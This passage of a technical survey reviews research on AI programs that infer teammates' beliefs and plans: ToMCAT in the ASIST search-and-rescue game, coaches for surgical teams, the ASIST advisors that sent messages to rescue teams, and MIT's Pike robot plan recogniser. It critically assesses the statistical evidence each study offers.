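Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission, because a team that had agreed on a key would probably keep it for the second. They ran five-fold cross-validation on 52 missions, training the model on four-fifths of them, testing it on the rest, and repeating until they had tested it on every mission. Human observers judged 12 further missions, and the researchers compared the observers' last answers, given 13 minutes into each mission, with ToMCAT's estimates at that point.

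| Missions | ToMCAT | Human observers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, cross-validated | 65% | Not tested | 33% |
| 12, with human observers | 41% | 33% | 33% |

The result on the 52 missions is clearly better than guessing, although accuracy varied a good deal between the five groups (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points). The comparison with people is much weaker evidence. ToMCAT's 41 per cent is about five right answers out of 12 missions, one more than the observers' 33 per cent. Somebody guessing at random would get five or more right 37 per cent of the time.

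Most of the errors came from missions in which players hardly used the blocks or made up their own uses for them. One player put block 2 outside rooms with rubble to clear. ToMCAT's library had only two keys, and neither included this use. Since no victim was in sight, ToMCAT treated the blocks as evidence for key B. Players also sometimes put down the wrong block and replaced it at once, and ToMCAT counted the mistake as evidence.

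Freeman and colleagues report a broader evaluation, in which six research groups' programs and a few human observers took four tests on 24 missions that the programs had not trained on. Two of the tests were predicting the team's score and inferring which parts of the building each player's map showed. The other two involved the keys. One was finding the player with the different key, and the other was a version of the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look. In the game's version, the player with the different key came to a room that a teammate had marked, and the program had to predict whether that player would go in. The people did better than every program on all four tests, and the programs were further behind on the two that involved the keys. The people could also hear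 the players talking, while the programs worked mainly from the game's event data.

Human observers are not always hard to match, though. In *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, Li, Zheng and colleagues had 50 people watch recordings of an earlier version of the game with one rescuer and predict what the rescuer would do next. They were right only 31 per cent of the time about whether the rescuer would enter a room, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Rescuers forgot which rooms they had searched and went back to them, and observers could not tell that a rescuer had forgotten a room until the rescuer returned to it.

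Success on these tasks also may not prove that a program has theory of mind. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that programs could handle the interactions in ASIST's studies, perhaps optimally, without it. In the block game, for example, a program could count how often each player put block 1 beside a victim and name the player with the highest count, without representing what anyone believed.

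### A team key that cannot change

ToMCAT assumes that the team adopts one key and keeps it for the whole mission. It can revise its estimate of that key as evidence arrives, but it cannot represent a team that used one key for six minutes and another for the remaining nine.

Suppose player 3, who has key B, marks two victims with block 1. The team then notices the conflict and agrees on key A, and player 3 marks the next two victims with block 2. Because the model treats player 3's key and the team's key as fixed, the order of these four blocks doesn't affect its estimates, which would be the same if player 3 had switched back and forth at random. With the illustrative probabilities above, and no evidence from the other players, the estimates for both keys would return to 50 per cent.

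This lowers ToMCAT's score less than one might expect, because the researchers scored it on who had received key B at the start, which never changes. But an agent working with the team would need to know which key the players are using now.

*Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*, by Li, Le and colleagues, allowed for such changes in the same game. Its system used a language model to find moments when players talked about the blocks, and treated each as a point where beliefs might have changed. It assumed that each player's key stayed the same between those points. For each interval, it counted actions that suggested which key a player was using, such as seeing a regular victim and then putting down block 2, and a neural network classified each player as using key A, key B or something else. The system was right 70.5 per cent of the time on four missions it had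 not trained on. That figure is not comparable with ToMCAT's, because the two systems performed different tasks.

The "something else" category covers teams that invent a new key, which ToMCAT could not represent. But the system can only detect a change that somebody talks about. Li and colleagues judged it unlikely that a player would switch keys without telling the others. That assumption is reasonable for a signalling code, which only works if teammates know it, but it would be riskier for plans in general.

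### A coach for the operating theatre

Sangwon Seo, Vaibhav Unhelkar and their colleagues have worked on a similar problem in medicine. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes software that would watch a surgical team and detect when two members understand the task differently. The researchers tested it on simulated staff, whose mistaken beliefs were also simulated.

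One simulation concerns protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin after heart surgery. The anaesthetist should give it in small amounts over five to ten minutes, because a single large dose can cause a dangerous reaction. Heparin is given as a single dose, so an inexperienced anaesthetist may assume that protamine is too. The surgeon is on the other side of a sterile drape and cannot see the mistake. In the simulation, a single dose caused an adverse reaction 80 per cent of the time.

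For each member, the coach considers every understanding x that the person might have and asks how well it explains what the person has done. For two members,

P(x₁, x₂ | actions) ∝ P(x₁) × Π P(a₁ | s, x₁) × P(x₂) × Π P(a₂ | s, x₂),

where a is a member's action, s is the visible state of the task, and each product runs over the steps so far. The coach picks the most likely x for each person and reports a misalignment if they differ.

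In 155 of 300 simulated operations, the anaesthetist wrongly intended to give a single dose of protamine. The coach had to detect this when the surgeon asked for the drug, before any was given. The main clue was how much the anaesthetist had talked, because the researchers had programmed anaesthetists with the correct understanding to communicate more. The coach detected 119 of the 155 mistakes, a recall of 76.8 per cent, and its overall accuracy was 66.3 per cent.

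| Anaesthetist's understanding | Coach reports a misalignment | Coach reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (155) | 119 | 36 |
| Correct (145) | 65 | 80 |

Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when a life is at stake, and a reminder to give the drug slowly would take only seconds. But the coach interrupted 45 per cent of the anaesthetists who were about to act correctly, and more than half of the anaesthetists in this simulation were about to make a mistake. If only one in a hundred were mistaken and the coach kept the same error rates, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Staff might soon start ignoring it, as Wilkins and colleagues feared controllers would.

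In the second simulation, a scrub nurse asks a circulating nurse for either sutures or a scalpel, and the circulating nurse may misunderstand. The coach can tell that a request was made but not which item was requested. It infers which item each nurse has in mind from the state of the operation and where the circulating nurse goes. Sutures are in a cabinet in the room and scalpels are in a storage area next door, so the route becomes more informative with every step. Five steps after the request, the coach detected 75.9 per cent of the misunderstandings. With the full sequence, which averaged about 30 steps, it detected 98.5 per cent, but by then the nurse might already have delivered the wrong tool.

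Like ToMCAT, these simulations are limited because each person's understanding stays fixed throughout the task. The researchers also gave the coach an exact description of how a person with each understanding would behave, which nobody has for a real surgeon.

### Learning how people change their minds

*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) addressed both problems with an algorithm called BTIL. It learns from recordings of a team at work how people act when pursuing a particular target and how likely they are to switch targets as the situation changes, so it can represent someone who sets off for one place and then decides to go to another. People need to label the targets in only some of the recordings.

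The researchers tested BTIL on two computer games. In Movers, two players carry boxes too heavy for either to lift alone, so they need to choose the same box. In Cleanup, one player can carry each bag, so they should choose different ones. To collect data on people, the researchers had 33 participants play with a software partner and report their targets as they went. When BTIL had labels for all of its training data, it was wrong about the participant's target at 14 per cent of the steps in Movers and 30 per cent in Cleanup. With labels for only a fifth of the data, it was wrong at 20 and 42 per cent. Random guesses were wrong more than 70 per cent of the time in both games.

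A coach also needs to decide whether to speak. The 2021 version reported any difference between two people's understanding, which would be a poor rule in Cleanup, where players are supposed to have different targets. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, replaced it with an estimate of what the difference would cost. Their system, TIC, intervenes when

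g(x*) − g(x̂) > c + δ.

Here x̂ is the set of targets the players seem to have, x* is the best set they could have, and g is the team's expected score with each set. The penalty for an interruption is c, and δ is an extra margin that prevents interruptions for small gains.

In Movers, for instance, an interruption counts as a loss of one step, and a later version of the system added a margin of five, so it interrupts only when it expects to save more than six steps. If the players are heading for different boxes and will probably lose eight steps before they sort it out, the system interrupts. If they would lose only four, it stays silent. The system therefore deliberately leaves some mismatches unreported. It may also interrupt players who agree, if they have agreed on a bad target.

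TIC's tests used only simulated players. TIC inferred the players' targets correctly more than 80 per cent of the time in two games and about 60 per cent in two others, and its advice improved their scores in all four. But no single rule for deciding when to intervene worked best in every game.

### Testing the coach with people

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried the approach with people in *Socratic*. Each team paired one person with a software robot. Neither could see much of the map or send messages, but the coach, Socratic, could see everything. When it expected a large enough gain, it paused the game, suggested a target and waited for the person to click "Confirm". The person could then follow or ignore the suggestion.

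The researchers trained the system on 40 people's games and tested it with 60 other people, half of whom had the coach. The tests used two games, Movers and Flood. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine had 30 steps to rescue seven people, some of whom they could reach only by repairing a bridge together.

| Game | Average score with coach | Average score without coach | Average interventions |
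|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and the Movers score already includes a deduction for each interruption. Participants found the coach more useful in Movers than in Flood. In written comments after the games, one person complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

The experiment shows that the whole system helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from detecting a mismatch. Socratic also had the location of everything and recommended the best available target, which would help a player with a limited view even if the two teammates had never disagreed. Comparing it with a coach that gave the same kind of advice at random moments would separate the two effects.

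### Watching a disagreement and being part of one

ToMCAT and the coaches from Seo and colleagues compare teammates' beliefs with one another, but an agent that has missed a change of plan needs to compare its own beliefs with the team's. If the hospital robot ran a flawless version of ToMCAT, the program would correctly report that the rescuers agree, since they have all moved to the west wing, and the robot would keep driving to the east wing.

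The robot could add its own plan to the comparison, as Kaminka and Tambe's pilots did, but it would have much less information than an observer. ToMCAT had access to all three players' screens, and Socratic had access to the whole map. Li and colleagues allowed for this difference by designing two tests for human observers of the block game, one in which they could watch the whole team and one in which they had only one player's view.

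Acting on a wrong belief can also keep an agent from seeing evidence that the belief is wrong. When Red marks a victim with block 2, an observer can see the victim on Red's screen and work out what Red means by the block. Green, with key B, sees only the block and walks past the one room where Green could discover the mistake. Green might learn something from finding a room marked with block 1 empty, but could easily conclude that somebody had already moved the victim.

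ToMCAT also started with the information that exactly one player had a different key, and what that key was. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that in real life an agent may have to work out what kind of difference exists. A team member may not even suspect a difference.

An observer that detects a disagreement can point it out and let the people settle it, but an agent that belongs to the team has to decide whether to change its own plan. Being outnumbered does not prove that it is wrong. If the team leader has just told a robot that the east wing is safe again, the robot will disagree with every rescuer who has not yet heard, even though its plan is the current one.

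## AI advisors that intervene in search-and-rescue teams

The programs in ASIST's second study only watched rescue teams and answered questions about them. In the third, they sent the players advice during the mission. Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe the purpose in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* as testing whether an AI could understand a team well enough to improve its motivation, coordination or score by giving or withholding advice. All three players were human, and the advisor, which was outside the team, could have a wrong model of them.

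*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a sample of 113 teams. Each team played two 17-minute missions in Minecraft, looking for victims in a partly collapsed building. Players spent the first two minutes at the entrance making a plan, and the building then opened for the remaining 15. For *The ToMCAT Dataset*, Pyarelal, Duong and colleagues ran the same missions with 40 teams of their own and encouraged players to use the planning time to discuss strategy and review what had gone well or badly in the previous mission.

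Each player had a different job and could detect something the others could not.

| Role | Main job | What only this player could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Stabilise victims | The type of injury |
| Engineer | Clear rubble and free trapped teammates | Which rooms were likely to collapse |
| Transporter | Carry victims, faster than the others can | From the door, whether a room held a victim |

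A victim with minor or moderate wounds was worth 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 but woke only if the medic and another player were both there. Each type of injury had its own safe zone, so nobody could deliver a victim correctly without the medic's diagnosis. The designers also included two disruptions: a further collapse that dropped new rubble in the players' way, and a loss of their map signal. Either could make a team abandon the plan it had made at the entrance.

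Six research groups each built an AI advisor. Each team had one of these, a human advisor, or no advisor. The AI advisors sent text messages to one, two or all three players. They could follow every player's actions, markers and field of view, while the human advisor watched a video feed. No advisor knew in advance where the victims or the dangerous rooms were.

### Comparing teams with and without advice

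Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning*, were surprised to find that teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly differently from teams with no advisor. This makes the AI advisors harder to judge, because an AI that matched the human advisor might still be no better than having no advisor. Teams with the researchers' own AI advisor had the lowest scores.

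Comparing conditions can show what an advisor caused if teams were randomly assigned to them. But each of the eight conditions had only about 14 teams, and scores in a single mission varied by roughly 140 points even among teams that communicated in similar ways. A difference of about 100 points between two conditions, or two critical victims, would barely be distinguishable from chance. The comparison could easily have missed a modest but useful effect.

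Teams without an advisor did better than teams with AI advice. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) argue that this was because stronger teams ended up in the no-advisor group by chance. They sorted 222 missions into eight clusters by what the players talked about, then ranked the clusters by average score. Of the 28 missions without an advisor, 16 fell into the three best clusters, compared with 9 of the 28 missions with Pynadath and colleagues' advisor.

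These counts don't establish that the teams started out different. The clusters are based on what players said during the missions, when the advisors were already sending messages, so a distracting advisor could have pushed its teams into the worse clusters. The imbalance is also no larger than expected by chance. A chi-square test of the spread of all eight conditions across the top, middle and bottom clusters gives a statistic of 13.6, and the average when there is no real difference is 14.

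Measurements taken before the missions are better evidence. Pynadath and colleagues report that the teams with their advisor generally scored lower on game skill before they started, which may explain part of the poor result. They also note that their advisor intervened less than any other and had no model of the task.

### An advisor that saw only teamwork

Pynadath and colleagues kept task-specific details out of their advisor so that it could move from search and rescue to another job without a redesign. The advisor had no direct view of the building or the players. It received only measurements from other research groups' software, which ASIST calls analytic components.

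Some of these described the players before the mission, including their anger, anxiety, gaming experience, sense of direction and skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Others tracked the team as it worked. One of these measured collective effort, communication and whether players were using the right skills and strategies, while others estimated how much players trusted one another, who was emerging as a leader, and whether the team was progressing on activities that needed more than one person.

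From these measurements the advisor estimated five hidden qualities of the team: how well it managed emotions, coordinated its actions, kept up motivation, tracked its resources and helped members who were struggling. It treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when the true state of things is hidden. After each new measurement o, it revised its belief b by the rule

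b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s),

where s is the team's previous state, s′ is its present state, a is the advisor's last action (which may have been to say nothing), and the sum runs over all the previous states. This is the hospital robot's version of Bayes' rule with one addition, the term P(s′ | s, a), which allows the state to change and lets the advisor's own messages change it.

In an example with invented numbers, coordination is either good or poor, and the advisor initially gives each a probability of 50 per cent. A well-coordinated team makes progress on a joint activity in 80 per cent of minutes, and a poorly coordinated one in 40 per cent. After one minute without progress, the probability that coordination is good falls to 25 per cent. After a second, it falls to 10 per cent, assuming the team has not changed between the two. If a message has a 20 per cent chance of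 turning poor coordination into good, sending it would raise the probability of good coordination to 28 per cent. The advisor's goal is to improve the five qualities, so it ranks sending the message above staying silent.

It could send a message only in certain situations, and each kind only once per mission.

| Message | When the advisor could send it |
|---|---|
| Reminder about a trapped player | Between missions, if someone had been stuck for a long time in the first |
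| Congratulations | A player had moved a victim to a treatment area |
| Report of an unresponsive player | A player had met none of a teammate's requests, after at least two |
| Reminder to help a teammate | A player had at least five unmet requests, whoever they were addressed to |
| Advice to explore more | Early in the mission |
| Advice to explore less | Late in the mission |
| Question about possible problems | The team had been mostly idle for a while |

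The researchers drew the links between measurements, hidden qualities and messages by hand, and set the strengths of those links using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork". They also built in the assumption that messages help, because otherwise the advisor would have had no reason to send any. The advisor's calculation could therefore determine which message looked most useful, but not whether advice was useful at all.

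### What changed after the advisor spoke

Each message appeared at most once per mission, so Pynadath and colleagues could compare the team's behaviour before and after it. They analysed 13 teams.

The advisors reported an unresponsive player in 18 missions, and unresponsiveness fell afterwards in 12 of them. After reminders to help a teammate, unmet requests became less frequent in only two of 20 missions. After congratulations, teams completed activities more often in every mission.

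The researchers read the first and third results as signs of a positive effect, but both have other explanations. If messages made no difference and unresponsiveness was equally likely to rise or fall, it would still fall in 12 or more of 18 missions about 12 per cent of the time. Missions in which the advisor reported an unresponsive player also had more unresponsive events, 46 on average compared with 26 in the others, and a team that is doing unusually badly will often improve without help. The advisor could send congratulations only after somebody had moved a victim, so the time before them included planning and the first search, when there was little to complete.

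The same problem makes the reminder's failure hard to interpret. Unmet requests may pile up as a mission gets busier. Pynadath and colleagues suggest instead that the reminder was irrelevant to what the teams were trying to do, because the number of times its condition occurred had almost no relationship with the final score. They did find a noticeable relationship between the score and players' unresponsiveness to each other.

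Each time a condition for a message arose, the advisor could have chosen at random, with even odds, whether to send it. The researchers could then have compared cases with and without the message to separate its effect from what would have happened anyway. With 13 teams and one message of each kind per mission, though, the sample would still have been small.

This advisor's teams had the lowest scores but the best result for collective effort, ahead of even the teams with the human advisor. The model had predicted that the advisor's congratulations would increase effort, among other things. If the advisor did increase effort, this did not lead to more rescued victims.

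### Kinds of advice and mission scores

Researchers at the University of Central Florida sorted the messages from all six AI advisors by content and compared them with results from each team's second mission. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) covers information, status updates and encouragement. A companion paper, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), covers messages that describe somebody's state of mind.

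| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation between its share and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | There is a victim nearby that can be moved | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | Keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| A player's state of mind | You seem to need help | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |

Encouragement was the most common kind of message, and teams that got proportionately more of it scored lower. One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 messages praising it for adapting its behaviour. Those 49 messages made up about 8 per cent of all the encouragement in the study.

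The number of messages about states of mind had a clearer negative correlation with the score (−0.29) than their share did. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of one another or told them what they already knew. For example, waking a critical victim takes a second person, so a player beside one probably already knows that help would be useful.

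None of these correlations shows that a kind of message caused a better or worse score. Advisors send "you seem to need help" to players who seem to need help, so struggling teams will receive more of these messages even if the messages do no harm. The shares of each kind of message also add up to 100 per cent, so a team with a larger share of encouragement must have a smaller share of something else. Some advisors sent a great deal of encouragement and others sent none, so a correlation across all the teams partly reflects differences between advisors.

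Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, analysed each advisor's teams separately. Teams that received a larger share of information from one advisor tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.54), while those that received a larger share of encouragement tended to score lower (−0.56). For another advisor, higher scores were correlated with advice about using each role's special abilities (0.68). Because each advisor had so few teams, the 0.54 correlation only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers explored many combinations at once and warn that some findings may be false positives.

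Players shared information by placing marker blocks. Among the teams with one advisor, those that received more messages about markers placed fewer of them. Bendell and colleagues write that the messages led to less use of markers, but the causation may run the other way, because an advisor that reminds people who forget their markers will send most of its reminders to the teams that place the fewest.

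The evidence on timing is even weaker. In their paper on information and encouragement, Williams and colleagues credit the advisors with getting information to the right person at appropriate times, but they counted kinds of messages without comparing early ones with late ones. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would have to send the same message at different moments. The 38 repetitions show only that at least one advisor lacked an adequate rule against repeating itself.

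### Did the missions call for a model of anyone's mind?

Nikolos Gurney, who helped build the decision-theoretic advisor, has since criticised ASIST's tasks. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that players could excel without much social interaction, which made the advisors' ability to model minds largely redundant. He would prefer tasks in which people hold different information and the situation is too complex for anyone to do well without working out what others believe.

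Players in the third study did have different information, since each role could detect something the others could not. However, they could tell one another over a voice channel or place a marker that put a symbol on everyone's map. An advisor could notice that the medic had left a victim unmarked and send a reminder without estimating what the medic thought the others knew.

Bendell and colleagues disagree with Gurney, saying that the advisors' advice came entirely from a theory of mind, not from "rote problem solving". Later in the same paper, they describe the information and strategy messages, which were among those correlated with better scores, as mostly rote facts about how the game works. An advisor needs only a clock to say that three minutes are left, and a count of victims to say that five are waiting for transport. The correlations are weak evidence of what helps, but they fit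 Gurney's criticism better than Bendell and colleagues' reply.

Gurney also grants that the advisors made valuable contributions. Pynadath and colleagues report that their advisor, which had no information about the task, performed about as well as the human and other AI advisors on some measures, and occasionally better. They conclude that a general-purpose advisor is feasible. Their evidence makes it plausible that such an advisor could raise effort, but not yet that it could raise scores.

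Adam Fouse of Aptima, which ran the programme's experiments with Arizona State University, was also cautious. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, he describes AI's ability to "inject the right information at the right time" as "a bit limited" and says a real-time AI team member is still in the future. He was speaking about the whole programme, including a later bomb-disposal study, and about advisors that predate the current generation of language models.

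*Assessing Routing Decisions of Search and Rescue Teams*, by Ustun, Jorvekar and colleagues, uses neural networks to assess the routes that rescuers choose, with the aim of guiding an advisor's interventions. Ustun was also a member of the decision-theoretic team, whose advisor could not assess routes. Route assessments would give an advisor evidence about the task as well as the teamwork, but it would still need to know the team's plan before it could call a route inefficient. For example, a long walk past three ordinary victims is sensible if the plan is to reach the critical victims, but a mistake if the plan is to clear the nearest rooms first.

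### Predicting trouble from the team's talk

Later researchers used the recordings to study how early an advisor could tell that a team was in difficulty. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) used only transcripts of what the players said. It applied a statistical method to find 12 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and represented each mission by its mixture of topics. Missions with similar mixtures formed the eight clusters that *TRIBE* later used to compare the advisors. Average scores ranged from 635 in the best cluster to 421 in the worst, where teams also tended to be inactive and to share work and conversation unevenly.

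The method predicted the mission's cluster correctly 47 per cent of the time from the first tenth of a transcript, compared with about 16 per cent for always guessing the largest cluster. Accuracy reached 76 per cent with about a third of the transcript and 90 per cent with half.

The researchers propose that an advisor check the team at the 10 per cent mark. If the conversation resembles that of a low-scoring cluster, the advisor uses the players' pre-mission profiles to decide whether to step in. It checks again at 30 per cent and intervenes if the conversation still resembles that of a low-scoring cluster and the measures of teamwork have not improved. It repeats this at 50 and 70 per cent if necessary. The researchers have not reported testing this with a live team.

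The accuracy figures are less impressive than they seem, because the method predicts the cluster of a whole transcript from part of the same transcript. By the halfway mark, it has already seen half of the text it is classifying. The cluster also accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in score. Most clusters contained mainly first missions or mainly second ones, which suggests that the method partly detects how experienced a team is.

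In their 2026 paper, Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also tracked how teams moved between clusters during missions. Most teams left their first cluster between 10 and 20 per cent of the way through, around the time planning ended and the search began. The method had therefore detected a real change in what the team was doing from words alone. The change was easy to detect because it happened at the same scheduled time in every mission and everybody knew it was coming.

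The same paper compares what happened after each advisor's messages. With Pynadath and colleagues' advisor, 26 of 80 messages (32.5 per cent) preceded a move to a better cluster and 16 (20 per cent) a move to a worse one. That is the best balance of any advisor, including the human, but a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six if moves in either direction were equally likely. This advisor also had many of the teams in low-ranked clusters, which had more room to rise than to fall.

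Teams with any of the six AI advisors moved between clusters in significantly different patterns from teams without an advisor, while teams with the human advisor showed no significant difference. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues take this to mean that the AI advisors altered the teams' natural course and the human went along with it. However, the test treats each move as independent, and the roughly 252 moves in each condition came from about 14 teams, so a few unusual teams could make an advisor look influential.

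The researchers also asked Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, to describe the clusters. It labelled the worst one "Good Communication" until they told it how each cluster had scored. They tried only this model, with three sets of instructions, and say stronger models may do better.

Another group has used the ASIST data to check simulations of teams. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents replace the human rescuers and then answer a version of the players' questionnaire about matters such as trust, coordination and leadership. Simulated teams would let researchers test many more advisors than 113 human teams allow. But the software pilot scored well with software partners and badly with people, so there is reason to test any advisor with humans before trusting simulated results.

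### No test of whether an advisor noticed a new plan

DARPA's *ASIST* calls for agents that infer their partners' goals, help maintain a shared model of the task, and adapt to sudden disruptions such as losing contact with a key teammate. These aims go beyond what the third study measured. The study recorded scores, rescues, the delay between finding a victim and rescuing one, trapped players, correct and incorrect markers, and many statistics calculated from these. None of its published measures appears to test whether an advisor noticed that the team had changed its plan. The closest by name, a "goal alignment ratio", describes the team rather than the accuracy of an advisor's beliefs about it.

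The second study could score beliefs about the swapped keys because the researchers had created the difference themselves. The third study had nothing comparable for plans. A collapse gave every team a reason to replan at a known time, but the score afterwards combines the players' response with the advisor's contribution, if any. A team could recover well while its advisor kept giving advice about the old plan.

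The decision-theoretic advisor would have been especially likely to mistake a change of plan for a breakdown in teamwork, because its measurements look much the same in both cases. Suppose the engineer asks the transporter to collect two victims with minor wounds, and the team then agrees to leave them until all the critical victims are safe. The requests are still unmet, so the advisor may report that the transporter is ignoring a teammate. If all three players stop to discuss a new plan, it may ask why they are idle. Its advice to explore early and less later assumes that the plan will change, but bases the timing on the clock instead of on the players.

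Long delays between finding victims and rescuing them can result from a team's strategy or from disorganisation. Bendell and colleagues describe a strategy in which players find and stabilise victims first, gather them in one place, and carry them all out near the end. An advisor would need to know which plan the players had chosen before it could tell whether a long delay was a problem.

In one message, an advisor did refer to a player's apparent plan when it told a teammate to coordinate with the medic, "who appears to be prioritizing the next victim regardless of severity". To send this, the advisor had to compare the medic's choices with an order it expected. Williams and colleagues coded the content of such messages but not whether they were true. If the team had just agreed to take victims in the order it found them, the message was a false alarm.

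Researchers could still check this with the public recordings, which include transcripts, video and every message the advisors sent. They could listen for the moments when a team agreed to change its plan, then measure how long each advisor kept giving advice that fitted the old one. They could also count each advisor's false alarms.

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes a later bomb-disposal study in which players could also answer an advisor by choosing from a set of replies. An advisor that suspected the team had a new plan could have asked about it and got an answer. The players' ratings would be a poor measure of whether the advisor had understood, because the team's performance did not significantly affect their opinions of it.

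## Robots whose partners follow a different routine

ASIST's advisors tried to help teams without having the teams' plans. A robot has an easier task if it starts with a plan that includes everything its partner might choose to do, because each choice the partner makes rules out some of the other possibilities. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes Pike, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that works this way. Pike carries out a plan shared by a person and one or more robots. It starts each robot action at a suitable time and makes the choices that the plan leaves to the robots.

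Pike uses one calculation both to recognise what the person is doing and to decide what the robot should do. It looks for combinations of the person's and the robot's choices that would complete the task.

### A breakfast with three possible outcomes

In the paper's example, Alice is late for work and wants a drink and some food within seven minutes. She will have either coffee in a mug or juice in a glass, and either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. Her robot fetches the coffee grounds or the juice, and then the cream cheese or the milk.

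A causal link connects an action that supplies a condition to a later action that needs it. Getting the mug supplies the condition "Alice has a mug", which she needs in order to pour coffee into it. The link fails if something removes the condition in between. Pike labels each link with the choices it depends on, since Alice will have a mug only if she chooses to get one. For the breakfast, the links and the deadline produce these rules (⇒ means "requires"):

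coffee ⇒ mug and coffee grounds

juice ⇒ glass and juice from the refrigerator

not (coffee and bagel).

The last rule comes from the deadline, because making coffee and toasting a bagel takes more than seven minutes. That leaves three possible breakfasts, and Pike narrows them down as it receives new information.

| What happens | Breakfasts still possible | What the robot should fetch |
|---|---|---|
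| (start) | Coffee and cereal, juice and cereal, juice and bagel | Not settled |
| Alice picks up the mug | Coffee and cereal | Grounds and milk |
| Alice picks up the glass instead | Juice and cereal, juice and bagel | Juice |
| Her cat then knocks over the toaster oven and breaks it | Juice and cereal | Milk |

If Alice picks up the mug, that determines her whole breakfast, but if she picks up the glass, her choice of food stays open until the cat breaks the toaster oven. Pike detects this by causal-link monitoring, which means it keeps checking that conditions needed later still hold. A bagel needs a working toaster oven, so Pike rules it out. Pike also rules out the bagel if Alice pours her juice so slowly that she no longer has time to toast it.

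A plan can still succeed after a link breaks if another option remains. But if the mug falls off the table after Alice has committed to coffee, she has no remaining option for breakfast, and Pike reports failure at once instead of waiting until she tries to pour. Kaminka and Tambe's pilots needed a check like this when all three agreed on a plan that was not working.

### When the person does something else

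Unlike the hospital robot, Pike can conclude that a person is following none of its plans, because it eliminates plans without assigning them probabilities. In an earlier paper on Pike, *Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams*, Levine and Williams (2014) explain that it cannot adapt if the person strays beyond the alternatives in the plan, but will immediately detect failure. It then signals the failure and stops, without asking the person what they are doing or trying to work it out. Levine and Williams hoped to add a planner that could then construct a new plan.

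How soon Pike detects the failure depends on its sensor data. A separate program identifies the person's choices and sends them to Pike. In the kitchen demonstration, that program used a camera to track the mug, the glass, the coffee grounds and the juice. If the person moved the mug at all, the program recorded that the person had chosen it.

Suppose Alice wants tea, which is not in the plan. She picks up the mug, so Pike infers that she wants coffee, and the robot fetches the grounds. If the camera does not track the kettle, nothing she does with the kettle will contradict the plan. Pike would detect the mismatch only when it was too late to make the coffee.

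Pike may also report failure when the person switches between two plans that Pike has been given. If Alice puts the mug back and takes the glass, she can still have juice and cereal. But Pike has already permanently recorded the mug as her choice, so no breakfast fits both observations. The designer could add a branch in which Alice changes her mind. However, Levine and Williams advise including only the most likely alternatives, because a plan that covered everything would take too long to process.

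### Tests of Pike

A person worked with real robots in two demonstrations. One was the drinks half of the breakfast. In the other, a person and several robots assembled part of an airplane wing, a job that required pliers and a temporary fastener. When the person picked up one of these, a robot fetched the other, and it waited if the person took both. The robots made the right choices, but the researchers left a user study for future work.

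The main comparison used 2,000 artificial tasks in which a simulated person made a series of choices and the robot had to match each one. Pike waited to see each choice, while a competing program guessed all of them in advance and made a new plan whenever a guess was wrong. Pike finished 13.4 per cent faster on average. Most of the gain came from not having to undo wrong actions, for example by putting down the coffee grounds before picking up the juice. If undoing them had taken no time, the gain would have been 2.2 per cent.

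These tasks suited Pike because the robot could always see the person's choice before making its own. They included no actions from outside the plan, so they did not test how well Pike detects a mismatch.

Pike reacts quickly because it does much of its reasoning before the task starts. In a separate test on 500 randomly generated plans, this preparation reached the 30-minute limit for 124 of them. Pike then carried out 75 plans, and in 85 per cent of those its longest pause was half a second or less. MIT CSAIL's *Risk-bounded Coordination of Human-Robot Teams through Concurrent Intent Recognition and Adaptation* describes a later extension that also estimates how likely each of the person's possible intentions is.

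### A partner who does not know the rules

Pike assumes that the person and the robot know the same set of workable plans. It can make any choice that leaves at least one of those plans open, even if the choice removes some of the person's options, because it expects the person to realise which options are gone. This assumption of shared knowledge can fail if the team members trained separately and learned different routines, or if one of them learns of an obstacle that the others have not heard about.

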